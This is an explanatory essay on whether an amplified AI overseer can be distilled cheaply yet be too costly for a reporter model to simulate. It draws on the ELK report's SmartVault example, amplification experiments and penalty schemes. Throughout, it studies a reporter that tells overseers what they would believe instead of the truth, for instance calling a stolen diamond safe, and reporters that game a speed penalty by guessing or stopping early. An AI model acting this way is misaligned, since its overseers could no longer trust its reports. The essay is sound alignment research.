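# Can an AI overseer be cheap to distill and still too expensive to simulate?

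## What are the two hopes, and why do they seem to conflict?

Iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are research programs in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Both address a problem with training AI models largely by judging their outputs, which is that a capable model may work on problems where its judges can no longer tell a good output from a bad one. Iterated amplification aims to build a better judge, called the amplified overseer, which is a human who answers questions with the help of many calls to AI assistants. ELK is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check.

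Researchers who work on amplification hope that a fast model that uses little computation can learn to give the answers of a slow overseer that uses a lot. Researchers pursuing some ELK strategies hope for nearly the reverse, that imitating the overseer takes so much computation that training produces a model that honestly reports its own knowledge, because doing so takes less. These hopes seem at first to conflict, but some of the same people have worked on both.

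### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, use an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. It guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner does not know how to operate them, so an AI system does. Its core is a predictor, a model that uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. People rate the forecasts, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for action sequences whose forecasts look good.

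The search cannot distinguish plans that keep the diamond safe from plans that only produce footage of a safe diamond. One plan may keep the robber out, while another may let him replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a full pedestal. Both plans lead to the same forecast, so they get the same rating. The owner can install more cameras, which helps until the search finds a plan that makes all of them show a safe diamond.

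But something in the predictor must differ between these plans. If the camera will show a diamond because somebody has tampered with it, the predictor has to take the tampering into account to get the footage right. That is roughly what "know" means in this literature. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition, but their informal criteria include that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and that the model predicts better because of it.

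The natural way to let the owner question the predictor is to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The overseers train the reporter on scenes they understand. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and they label the answers themselves. They hope the reporter will stay truthful about scenes that no human could label.

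### Two reporters with the same score

To find out how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of what depends on what. Its nodes are variables: whether a robber is inside, whether a screen covers the lens, what the camera shows. An arrow from "screen" to "footage" means that the footage depends on the screen. Each node carries the probabilities of its own values given the values of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows pointing into it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of all these, as in the standard formula that Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, use:

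p(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(x_M | parents of x_M)

Running a net forward is easy. You start at the top, draw a value for each node, and follow the arrows down to the footage. Running it backward, from the footage to its causes, is called inference, and it can take a great deal of computation because many different histories could have produced the same footage.

The predictor's Bayes net may look different from the human's. A human might have one node for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag." The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement of the ELK work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano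 and his coauthors want a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, so one coherent case where a strategy fails is enough to reject it.

There are two possible reporters in this setting. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. It searches the points in space for the diamond, sets the human's "where is the diamond" node to match, and answers from that. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It feeds these into a copy of the human's net, infers what a person would conclude after watching, and gives that as its answer.

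An earlier post by Christiano, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, has a compact notation for the difference. Let s′ be a history of events in the AI's terms and s a history in human terms. O′(s′) is the footage that s′ would produce according to the AI's model, and O(s) is the footage a human would expect from s. Direct translation is a map c that takes each s′ to the matching s. Simulation goes the long way round, through the footage:

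c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

c\* gives the probability that a human would assign to each history after seeing what the camera shows. Suppose that in one history there is a cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show one. The map c distinguishes the two histories, but c\* sends both to "there is a cat" because the human sees only the footage.

In the vault, the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" come out like this:

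| What happens | What the overseer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | It is there | No | Yes |

The overseers can label the safe diamond and the visible theft. They cannot correctly label the hacked camera, because it fools them, so a careful training set leaves such cases out. The overseer is right about the remaining cases, so a reporter that tells the truth and a human simulator, which repeats what the overseer believes, give the same answers and get the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the overseer's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside and focus on the tie, because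 even with perfect labels it is unclear which reporter training would produce. Five years later, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the same two terms to explain ELK. It trains language models under a range of oversight quality in the hope that they generalize to a better evaluator than any available.

When the loss doesn't distinguish between the two reporters, training could favor the one that takes fewer parameters to specify, or the one that needs less computation per answer. A lone human overseer may be fairly easy to simulate compared with translating from an enormous and unfamiliar net, so training could favor the reporter that simulates the human over the one that translates honestly.

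### A better overseer, made cheap

One response is to make the overseer harder to fool, for example by iterated amplification. In the version Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a human expert splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to predict the answers this group produces. As the model becomes a better assistant, the group's answers improve, and the model learns from those better answers. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human, but needs only the compute of one model to answer.

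Two terms describe how the large team becomes the single model. Distillation is training a model that uses little compute to give the answers that a more compute-intensive process gives. Amortization is using compute once, in training, so that later answers need little compute because the model doesn't repeat the reasoning. A chess player who meets a mating pattern for the first time might need ten minutes to work out that if she gives up her queen, the rook has to take it, and then the king has no square to escape to. A few hundred games later, she has amortized that calculation and sees the pattern at a glance. If she then teaches a pupil by pointing at positions and saying "winning" or "losing," he can learn to recognize the pattern just as quickly without ever working it out. Teaching him this way is distillation, and it also amortizes her work, because he doesn't have to repeat her calculation.

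The idea of amortization is older than the alignment debate. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes amortized inference in a Bayes net as doing computation up front to answer a wide range of later queries quickly. Gershman and Goodman give the example of a well-known puzzle picture made of blotches that most people struggle to make out. Once people have seen the dalmatian in it, they recognize it instantly every time. In experiments reported in the same paper, people judged whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect, and they answered a complicated question faster after answering a simpler one that formed part of it.

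Machines can do this with chess as well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network of 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, which searches through possible continuations. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in the positions of ten million games, which would take about 8,864 days without parallel machines. The network does no explicit search, yet it earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Against other programs it was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move. So the network captured much of what Stockfish gains by searching, but not all of it.

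### The conflict

Paul Christiano is the first author of both the amplification paper and the ELK report. The ELK report assumes that amplification and similar methods succeed in producing AI assistants that do science and honestly describe the results, within the limits of their abilities and budget. It argues that ELK remains unsolved even then.

The predictor learns about the world by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss. The overseer and the assistants learn by something closer to science, in steps that people can follow. These two methods are not guaranteed to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of compute. In the ELK report's example, a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does could take much more compute to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. A solution to ELK has to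 use little more compute than training the predictor alone, or people in a hurry will skip it. Within that limit, the amplified overseer may never learn some fact about transistors that the predictor uses to corrupt the camera's memory. A reporter that gives the amplified overseer's answers will then say that the diamond is safe. The ELK report still calls this reporter a human simulator, even though the "human" is now a person assisted by many AIs.

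However, a reporter that has to imitate a person plus a crowd of assistants, each perhaps as capable as the predictor, might have far more work to do than one that imitates a lone person. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano had raised the possibility that the honest answer could become simpler than the imitation if AI helpers gathered the overseer's observations in a sufficiently complex way. He had in mind helpers that design new sensors, which was not how he usually pictured amplification. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for solving ELK, comes closer to the amplified case. Its human simulator represents the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps them train the next. According to the review, such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to favor it.

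The expensive-overseer defense is the hope that making the overseer require a lot of computation to simulate will steer training toward the direct translator. It needs some pressure against long computations, such as a speed penalty, which is a term in the training loss that grows with the computation a reporter uses per answer. The direct translator could then have an advantage, since it can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done.

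None of these works sets the defense against amplification in a single argument, but the pieces fit together easily:

1. Iterated amplification works only if a cheap model can reproduce the answers of the expensive overseer.
2. The expensive-overseer defense works only if reproducing those answers is costly.
3. So if amplification succeeds, the defense fails, and if the defense succeeds, amplification fails.

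The argument is strong. When distillation works, it produces a model that gives the amplified overseer's answers with little compute, and such a model is effectively a human simulator. The amplification team would have deliberately built the shortcut that a reporter might otherwise discover by accident.

The argument shifts between two meanings of "costly." Everyone agrees that the amplified overseer takes a lot of computation to run, because it uses many assistants and a great deal of reasoning on every question. That is the reason for distilling it, and it also makes the defense sound plausible. But the defense needs an overseer that is hard to predict. A process can take a lot of work to run and still be easy to predict, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a planning committee may spend six months on each application, but if it approves nineteen out of twenty, any local builder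 can forecast the result without attending a hearing. Nobody can forecast a lottery draw, even though it takes only a minute to run.

Amplification relies on a model being able to predict an overseer's answers without running the overseer's full computation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say that training discards the breakdown into subquestions, and that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it. A reporter could also predict the overseer's answers this way, because a speed penalty applies only to the reporter's own computation, not to the overseer's. According to the Alignment Research Center, the hope that the stronger simulator will be too complex requires both a new argument for why it is complex and a way to ensure that the complexity matters for predicting the training data.

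## What does iterated amplification need from distillation?

In each round of iterated amplification, a human H answers questions by asking copies of the current model, M(n−1), k subquestions. The researchers train a new model, M(n), to produce H's answers directly. M(n) then replaces M(n−1) as H's assistant for the next round.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask one copy of the model which design is more useful, another which costs less, and another what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H then decides how much each consideration matters. Finding out which system works better would take about ten years, so no outside score can guide the training. The model can learn the goal only from how H splits questions and combines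 answers.

At first the model answers at random and doesn't help H, but she can answer some easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. With that model's help, H can answer slightly harder questions, and the next model learns those answers. The team only has to be a little better than its members. If H with ten copies of the model does 10 percent better than a single copy, the next model still has something to learn.

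### A tree that nobody runs

M(5) learned from H working with M(4), which learned from H working with M(3), and so on down. If all these imitations were perfect, M(5) would give the same answer as a huge tree of people, each of whom splits her question and hands the parts to the people below. Christiano calls the unlimited version of this tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH." HCH is a human with access to a machine that answers every question exactly as she would with access to the same machine. The questions have to get easier on the way down, because if H passed on every question unchanged, the tree would be an endless chain of people, none of whom did any work on the question.

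Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), describes the tree in amplification as implicit. Training approximates its answers, but nobody ever builds it. Some made-up numbers show how much work this saves. Take k = 10 and five rounds, starting from a first model M(0). To unroll the tree for round n, replace each call to a later model with another human who makes ten calls of her own, until only calls to M(0) are left. The totals are:

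human steps = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1)

calls to M(0) = kⁿ

| Round | Human steps in the unrolled tree | Calls to M(0) in the unrolled tree | What the overseer costs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 human step, 10 calls to M(0) |
| 2 | 11 | 100 | 1 human step, 10 calls to M(1) |
| 3 | 111 | 1,000 | 1 human step, 10 calls to M(2) |
| 4 | 1,111 | 10,000 | 1 human step, 10 calls to M(3) |
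| 5 | 11,111 | 100,000 | 1 human step, 10 calls to M(4) |

If a human step takes fifteen minutes, the round-five tree requires almost 2,800 hours of human work for a single question. In training, H spends fifteen minutes on that question and M(4) answers ten subquestions. After training, M(5) answers in one call. If each round needs 10,000 examples, five rounds take 50,000 human steps, which is enough for only four complete trees.

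In each round of iterated amplification, distillation only has to train a model to do in one call what took a human step and ten calls. These savings multiply, so five rounds can reduce a tree of 100,000 calls to one call without any single round having to make the whole reduction. M(5) might still be too small to hold everything the tree computes.

Errors also compound from round to round. Suppose M(0) is right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and H needs all ten subanswers to be right. Even if every distillation is perfect, H is right about 90 percent of the time in round one, 37 percent in round two, and less than once in 20,000 questions in round three. To avoid this, H has to catch mistakes, for instance by asking the same question in two ways or by choosing subquestions whose answers she can check.

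### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and his coauthors tried the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. They replaced H with a hand-written program that could split a question, combine the answers, and look up elementary facts, such as whether a link joins two points.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
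| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other? | Find the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
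| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Wildcard search is the clearest example of how the method avoids computing the full tree. A pattern of six blanks fits 64 strings, so the unrolled tree has 64 lookups and 63 additions. The program does at most one split and one addition at a time. The model that learns from it is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It reads the entire function at once and has a fixed number of layers with no recursion.

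The researchers also distilled the expert by training a second network, H′, to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers. H′ then generated the training data for the main model, which is why so few calls to the program were enough. Models trained directly on correct answers, for comparison, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown and needed about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the goal as matching direct training with less information, not beating it.

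Errors built up, but slowly. The trained model was always a little less accurate than the overseer it imitated, and the overseer was a little less accurate on questions one level deeper, because it needed several correct subanswers. Some of the splitting rules contained checks. In the shortest-path task, for example, the program tested whether a proposed first step was next to the starting point and returned a question mark if not.

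These experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable and that a model can keep up with an improving overseer. Christiano and his coauthors acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence that people can split up the questions they care about. All five tasks have known algorithms and neat decompositions, and the "expert" had no blind spots.

### Tests since then

OpenAI planned to repeat the work with real people. But no experiment published since the start of 2025 appears to have run the full loop, in which humans split hard questions and one model after another learns from the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at scalable oversight, the wider family of methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, and finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. According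 to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is still an open question which tasks people can usefully split up, and how to keep the original goal intact when they do.

Newer experiments test repeated distillation alone. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a language model attempts a fixed set of planning problems, a program picks out the correct solutions, and the next generation trains on them together with the successes of earlier generations. Planning improved significantly over five generations. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses a small programming language for transforming text, in which an interpreter can check any solution exactly. The model improved each round, but the gains did not accelerate. When allowed many attempts per problem, the original model overtook the trained one, because training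 had made rare successes common without adding new ones.

Neither experiment has anything like H. Both rely on an exact checker, which amplification is meant to work without, and in both the model attempts whole problems instead of combining answers to smaller ones. The ceiling in the self-training experiment may therefore not apply to amplification, where the new ability is supposed to come from combining answers.

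The evidence on whether H adds anything is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a test of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in AI output. CriticGPT did better than individual humans, but a human working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If that were true of H and her assistants, M(n) would be learning from a teacher no better than M(n−1), and the loop would stop producing better models. The result is a reason for concern but doesn't refute amplification, because CriticGPT comments on finished work, while H's ten assistants answer subquestions.

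### What a faithful copy has to match

People who hope for "faithful" distillation can mean different things. For example, the model that learned wildcard search might match its overseer's sums on functions like those in its training data, which the researchers drew at random. It might match them on every possible function, including one designed to confuse it. Or it might reproduce the overseer's reasoning, filling in one blank after another and adding up the results.

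Amplification doesn't need the model to reproduce the reasoning, and an M(5) that did so would have to do the work of 100,000 calls.

The loop can keep improving as long as the model's answers match the overseer's on the training distribution, the range of questions the model trains on. That range has to include both the questions people care about and the subquestions H will ask in the next round. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers chose the range so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing. For real tasks, the designers would have to work out what to include.

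Safety also depends on how the model handles questions unlike any in its training. It will meet such questions in use, and a single disastrous answer might do great harm. If the overseer is safe, a model that matched it on every question would be safe too, but no finite set of examples can guarantee that match. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a forum post criticizing amplification, Christiano distinguishes a performance guarantee, which covers only the training distribution, from a control guarantee, which must also cover unfamiliar situations. He doesn't think the model must generalize like a human to provide control. He is willing to accept that it will make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but he hopes to rule out a model that works against its user, for example by secretly plotting to kill everyone.

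The safety argument requires the distilled model to match the overseer's answers on the training distribution. Elsewhere, the model may fail, but it must not deliberately do harm. Ordinary distillation doesn't ensure this, because a loss measured on the training questions is the same whether the model fails harmlessly or maliciously on other questions.

### When copying the overseer is enough

If distillation went perfectly, the model would match the amplified overseer on every question. It would then be a human simulator, which is the failure to avoid in ELK but the goal in amplification. Whether that is a failure depends on what the overseer knows. If she knows that a thief has hacked the SmartVault's camera, a perfect copy of her will say that the diamond is gone, just as the direct translator would. Barnes says that an alignment technique should create an overseer who knows everything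 the model knows.

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define this. It compares a question-answering system A, such as a human with assistants, with some other computation C. You learn what A believes by asking it. C may not be able to answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of reading beliefs into what it does. For example, if a program prints 1 for some large number, and would have printed 0 had the number not been prime, you can say the program knows the number is prime.

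Now let E₁ stand for A's expectations, E₂ for C's, and E for those of an outside observer. A's beliefs dominate C's, from the observer's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

where Φ is any reasonably simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. In words, the observer keeps trusting A's estimate whatever she learns about C's. Suppose the overseer gives a 90 percent chance that the diamond is in the vault, and the predictor gives 5 percent. If the overseer dominates the predictor, an observer who hears both numbers should still say 90. In the hacked vault she clearly shouldn't, because the predictor's number reflects the tampering and the overseer's doesn't. The overseer lacks something that the predictor has.

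No fixed system can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets A grow with C. He calls a family of such systems universal if, for every C, the matching A dominates it. Ideally A would need only a constant factor more resources than C. Such an overseer would be very hard to trick. If C proposed a computer design with a working back door, A would know about the back door. The definition concerns what an observer expects, so C could still get lucky with an assumption that A considers silly.

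Christiano's examples suggest where this might fail. If C makes a few logical deductions from axioms that fit the data, HCH can follow the same steps and come to trust the axioms for the same reason. If C simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it, HCH also has to work out which atoms make up Alice and what they imply about her. ELK later took up much the same mapping problem. Christiano worries most about opaque computations that "just work," where nobody has an argument for why they succeed. He also thinks none of the practical versions of amplification and debate he lists would be universal without additional mechanisms.

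In the ELK report's example, the predictor learns a fact about transistors that the overseer never learns, so universality fails. Copying the overseer is therefore safe in amplification only if universality holds, which the ELK report deliberately does not assume.

### The molecule objection

In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano says that amplification requires learning all the subtasks to be not much harder than learning the original task. He does not treat the computation time of the whole tree as a constraint, and he expects it to be "exorbitant." Distillation can therefore fail because the subtasks are too hard to learn, regardless of the size of the tree.

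The discussion gives the example of predicting some property of a molecule. Given enough measurements, a neural network might learn to do this from patterns in the data. Under amplification, H has to split the task into subtasks. If she knows quantum mechanics, one subtask will be to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder to learn than predicting one property. If she doesn't, one subtask will be to discover quantum mechanics, which is harder still. Either way, the next model gets stuck on a subtask that a directly trained network could skip.

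Language translation raises the same difficulty. In 2018, networks could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences. But a human who breaks translation into small steps has to use something like linguistics, and no network seemed able to learn enough linguistics to rebuild translation from it. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification. Without this restriction, he argued, the method would be almost trivial, because the people inside HCH could do all the research needed to build a safe AI and then give that AI the question.

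Christiano's answer to the molecule example is that the prediction doesn't require quantum mechanics. Amplification should find and use whatever structure lets the directly trained network succeed. Sometimes that structure will be an opaque rule that happens to fit the data. If someone hides a random circuit of twenty logic gates in a box and shows you only its inputs and outputs, at some point you can only guess and check, however clever your approach to alignment. Amplification would then have to include some trial and error. Christiano wants to keep this to a minimum, because searching for whatever works brings back the usual risks of machine learning.

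Another, more direct solution from the discussion is to let H train a separate network on the measurements and consult it like any other assistant. Christiano agreed that things could end up looking that way, but he thought there were more natural ways to do it.

The separate network gives H her prediction without anyone having to distill a physics simulation, but it doesn't give her access to what the network has learned. Christiano adds that for amplification to work, it probably has to replicate or verify most of the thinking that the network does implicitly, or the overseer can't judge what the network produces. H has a number and a record of past accuracy, but she can't follow the steps that led to the number. Like the predictor in the SmartVault, the network may have learned something about the molecule that she has no way to ask about.

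## Why would an expensive overseer deter a model from simulating it?

A stronger overseer alone does not solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues try several stronger overseers for the SmartVault, and for each one they find a human simulator that can match her labels. But the simulator has to do more work each time, and the expensive-overseer defense is meant to use that extra work to make training favor the direct translator.

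### Stronger overseers, busier simulators

The weakest overseer only watches the footage. A stronger one operates the vault herself, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the scene. She can label tampering that a watcher would miss, because she planned it. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of three and builds her plan on one of them. A watcher thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets this training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

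The simulator can recover by doing the best inference possible in the human's model of the world, instead of imitating a watcher with three ideas. Here that means checking all hundred weaknesses, so it finds number 9. It may still miss some of the operator's tricks, but Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor misses those too, so the direct translator also gets them wrong and the two reporters are tied again. In use, the vault's AI might exploit a fact about transistors that is not in the human's model, and the simulator could not find it by checking human ideas.

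So the next overseer gets AI assistants that do research and explain the results to her. She can then stage attacks that rely on the new science, and a simulator limited to the old human model will mislabel them. To match her, a simulator has to reason with everything she and her assistants have learned.

But as in the earlier protein-folding example, the predictor may have learned something that the overseer could not have discovered with the resources it had for research. Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science." Somebody could refute it by showing that groups of people with assistants can learn anything gradient descent can learn, using similar resources.

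The counterexample depends on that compute budget. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one participant asked whether unlimited compute would solve ELK, but noted that other counterexamples might remain that were harder to formulate.

| Who labels the training scenes | What a simulator must do to match her | What can still fool it |
|---|---|---|
| A person watching the footage | Infer what a watcher would conclude | Tricks a watcher would not think of |
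| A person who planned the tampering | Check every idea a person could have had | Facts missing from the human model |
| A person with AI assistants | Do the same with all the science the budget can buy | Facts the budget could not buy |

Under a proposal called imitative generalization, people would adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but they might not find any diamonds in that model. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better labels are not enough. The training has to penalize something about how the simulator works, because its answers contain nothing to penalize.

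### Penalizing length

A penalty of this kind is a regularizer, an extra term in the loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty in the loss. If two reporters answer every training question equally well, the one with the lower penalty has the lower loss for any λ above zero, however small.

One candidate is a complexity penalty, which favors reporters with short descriptions. Christiano and colleagues sketch it as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, which encourages small parameters. The penalty seems at first to favor the honest reporter, the direct translator, which only has to specify where the predictor keeps each human concept. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model, a method of inference, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. If the reporter answers only one type of question, such as where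 the diamonds are, the translator needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model.

This fails if the predictor is large enough. The simulator's length depends on the model of the human, which doesn't grow if the human stays the same, but the translator may have to grow with the predictor. To count the people in a room from a model of rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If the predictor models the world as molecules, the rule also has to specify which molecules make up a body, and a rule for atoms or fields is longer still.

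Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their neighbors. Their predictor tracks every cell. Their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. To find one of these objects, the translator has to store its exact pattern of cells. As the objects get larger, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, but the human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so at some size the simulator becomes the shorter program.

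The physical world has finite complexity, so the translator can't grow forever. But the simulator only needs to be slightly shorter than the translator to be preferred. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked whether the translator could be made shorter by reusing what the predictor has already computed. The translator then wouldn't have to describe how to compute the answer, but it would still have to describe where to find the answer in the predictor's computation.

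### Penalizing time

A speed penalty charges the reporter for computation instead. Let z be the predictor's internal state, q a question, and t(q, z) the time the reporter takes to answer. Training then minimizes the average of

answer loss + λ × t(q, z)

over the training questions. In the pseudocode that Christiano and colleagues give, λ is 0.1, and the program starts a clock, runs the reporter, and stops the clock. They note that in practice one would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and its input, so that gradient descent can work out how to reduce it.

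If both reporters always answer correctly, the difference between their losses is

λ × (simulator's time − translator's time)

and the direct translator wins if it is faster. It has a good chance of being faster on a single question, because it can look up the answer, while the simulator has to do inference in the entire human model.

A large predictor could also remove this advantage. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator might have to read many of them to answer even a simple question. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare its stored pattern with the grid cell by cell. If the simulator always took the same amount of time, it would be the faster reporter when the predictor was big enough, and the speed penalty would fail for the same reason as the complexity penalty.

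But the simulator's running time may not stay the same. To match a capable overseer, it has to do inference as well as it can, and inference can use almost any amount of computation. If the operator's plan combines three of the hundred weaknesses, there are 161,700 possible combinations. The predictor may have had to work out which three she used in order to forecast the footage. The translator can reuse that result, while the simulator has to work it out again. A more capable predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse, so the translator's advantage could grow as the AI improves.

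This is the best argument for the expensive-overseer defense, but the training questions might not be hard enough for it to hold. If the simulator can answer them all with a modest, fixed amount of inference, translation will again be slower than simulation when the predictor is large.

Some inference problems are hard. If the camera shows an encrypted message, working out the original text could take an impractically long time. But the predictor can't decrypt the message either, so the direct translator has no decrypted text to report. Neither reporter can answer the question, so training on it doesn't favor one over the other.

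| | The predictor has worked out the answer | The predictor has not |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to infer from the actions and footage | Both reporters answer quickly | The simulator may do better |
| Hard to infer from the actions and footage | The translator is quick; the simulator is slow or wrong | Neither can answer |

A useful training question therefore needs an answer that the overseer knows and that is hard to infer from observations but easy for a reporter to get by reading the predictor. Suppose the owner turns off the lights and has the vault's mechanical arms replace the diamond with glass, using several hundred motor commands. When the lights come back on, the stone looks the same but throws slightly different reflections on the wall. The predictor has to keep track of the swap to get the reflections right. The owner knows about the swap because she planned it, but a simulator has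 to work out from the commands where each arm went in the dark.

The reporter might find an easier way to save time than direct translation. If the owner turns off the lights only when she is about to swap the stone, the reporter only needs to know that the lights went out. Christiano and colleagues say that the training questions must make direct translation an efficient way to save time, and that no other change to the simulator can save more. They have no general method for producing such questions. If they had to train a powerful system at short notice, they would ask highly skilled people to invent the questions case by case. They can't rule out that a clever enough dataset would work, but they don't say the same of the complexity penalty.

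### How hard should the penalty push?

The size of λ becomes important once a reporter can save time by getting some answers wrong. In a made-up example, one training question in a hundred is hard. The direct translator takes one unit of time on every question, while a simulator takes half a unit on an easy question and 1,000 units on a hard one. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. A guess takes no time and has a 50% chance of being wrong.

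| Reporter | Average time | Average answer loss | Total loss, λ = 0.1 | Total loss, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.0010 |
| Simulator that works everything out | 10.5 | 0 | 1.050 | 0.0105 |
| Simulator that guesses on hard questions | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.0055 |
| Hybrid that simulates on easy questions and translates on hard ones | 0.505 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.0005 |

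The patient simulator scores far worse than the other two under either penalty. Under the heavier penalty, though, guessing beats direct translation, because the penalty for the extra time outweighs the loss from getting the hard questions wrong. In this example, the translator beats the guesser only if λ is below about 0.01, roughly the share of hard questions.

The hybrid beats everything else in both columns, provided it can tell easy questions from hard ones without extra computation. It isn't safe, because a question about a hacked camera may look easy. But Christiano and colleagues would count it as progress. They only need honesty to be useful in training, even if it isn't the best policy, so that the winning reporter contains a direct translator. They think the hardest part of ELK is probably finding any training problem whose solution is direct translation.

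"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a rule that, whenever the reporter reads one of the predictor's results, adds the computation used to produce that result to the reporter's total. Suppose a thief puts up a screen to hide an empty pedestal, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out the rest of the footage, because seeing the rip would change what a human believes.

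A bad reporter can save time here too. A thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he takes the diamond, but it is already clear that no human will believe the diamond is gone. A reporter can then answer "safe" right away if it stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If that shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it.

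### Few labels, giant ratios

In the comments under the announcement of the ELK report, a reader questioned the argument against the complexity penalty, which assumes that the simulator's length stays fixed while the translator's grows. The reader argued that a bigger predictor comes with a bigger budget, which allows for better assistants. The overseer then learns more and the simulator has more to describe, so its length could grow too.

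One of the report's authors agreed that the point applied to description length as well as time, but put more weight on time for two reasons. It seems plausible that somebody could find a source of computational difficulty that keeps growing with the AI. It is less clear that such a source exists for description length, because there may be a limit to how complicated the best human understanding can get.

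The other reason concerns the assistants, which would probably share their parameters with the predictor, since training a separate set would add a lot to the cost. The predictor would then already contain most of the complexity that the assistants bring to the overseer. But it wouldn't already do their computation, because the overseer can run them for a very long time on one question. This is feasible because ruling out the bad reporters takes few high-quality labels. The author concluded that there could be "giant ratios" between the overseer's compute and the model's, but added that length and time differ only in degree and that these were not strong views.

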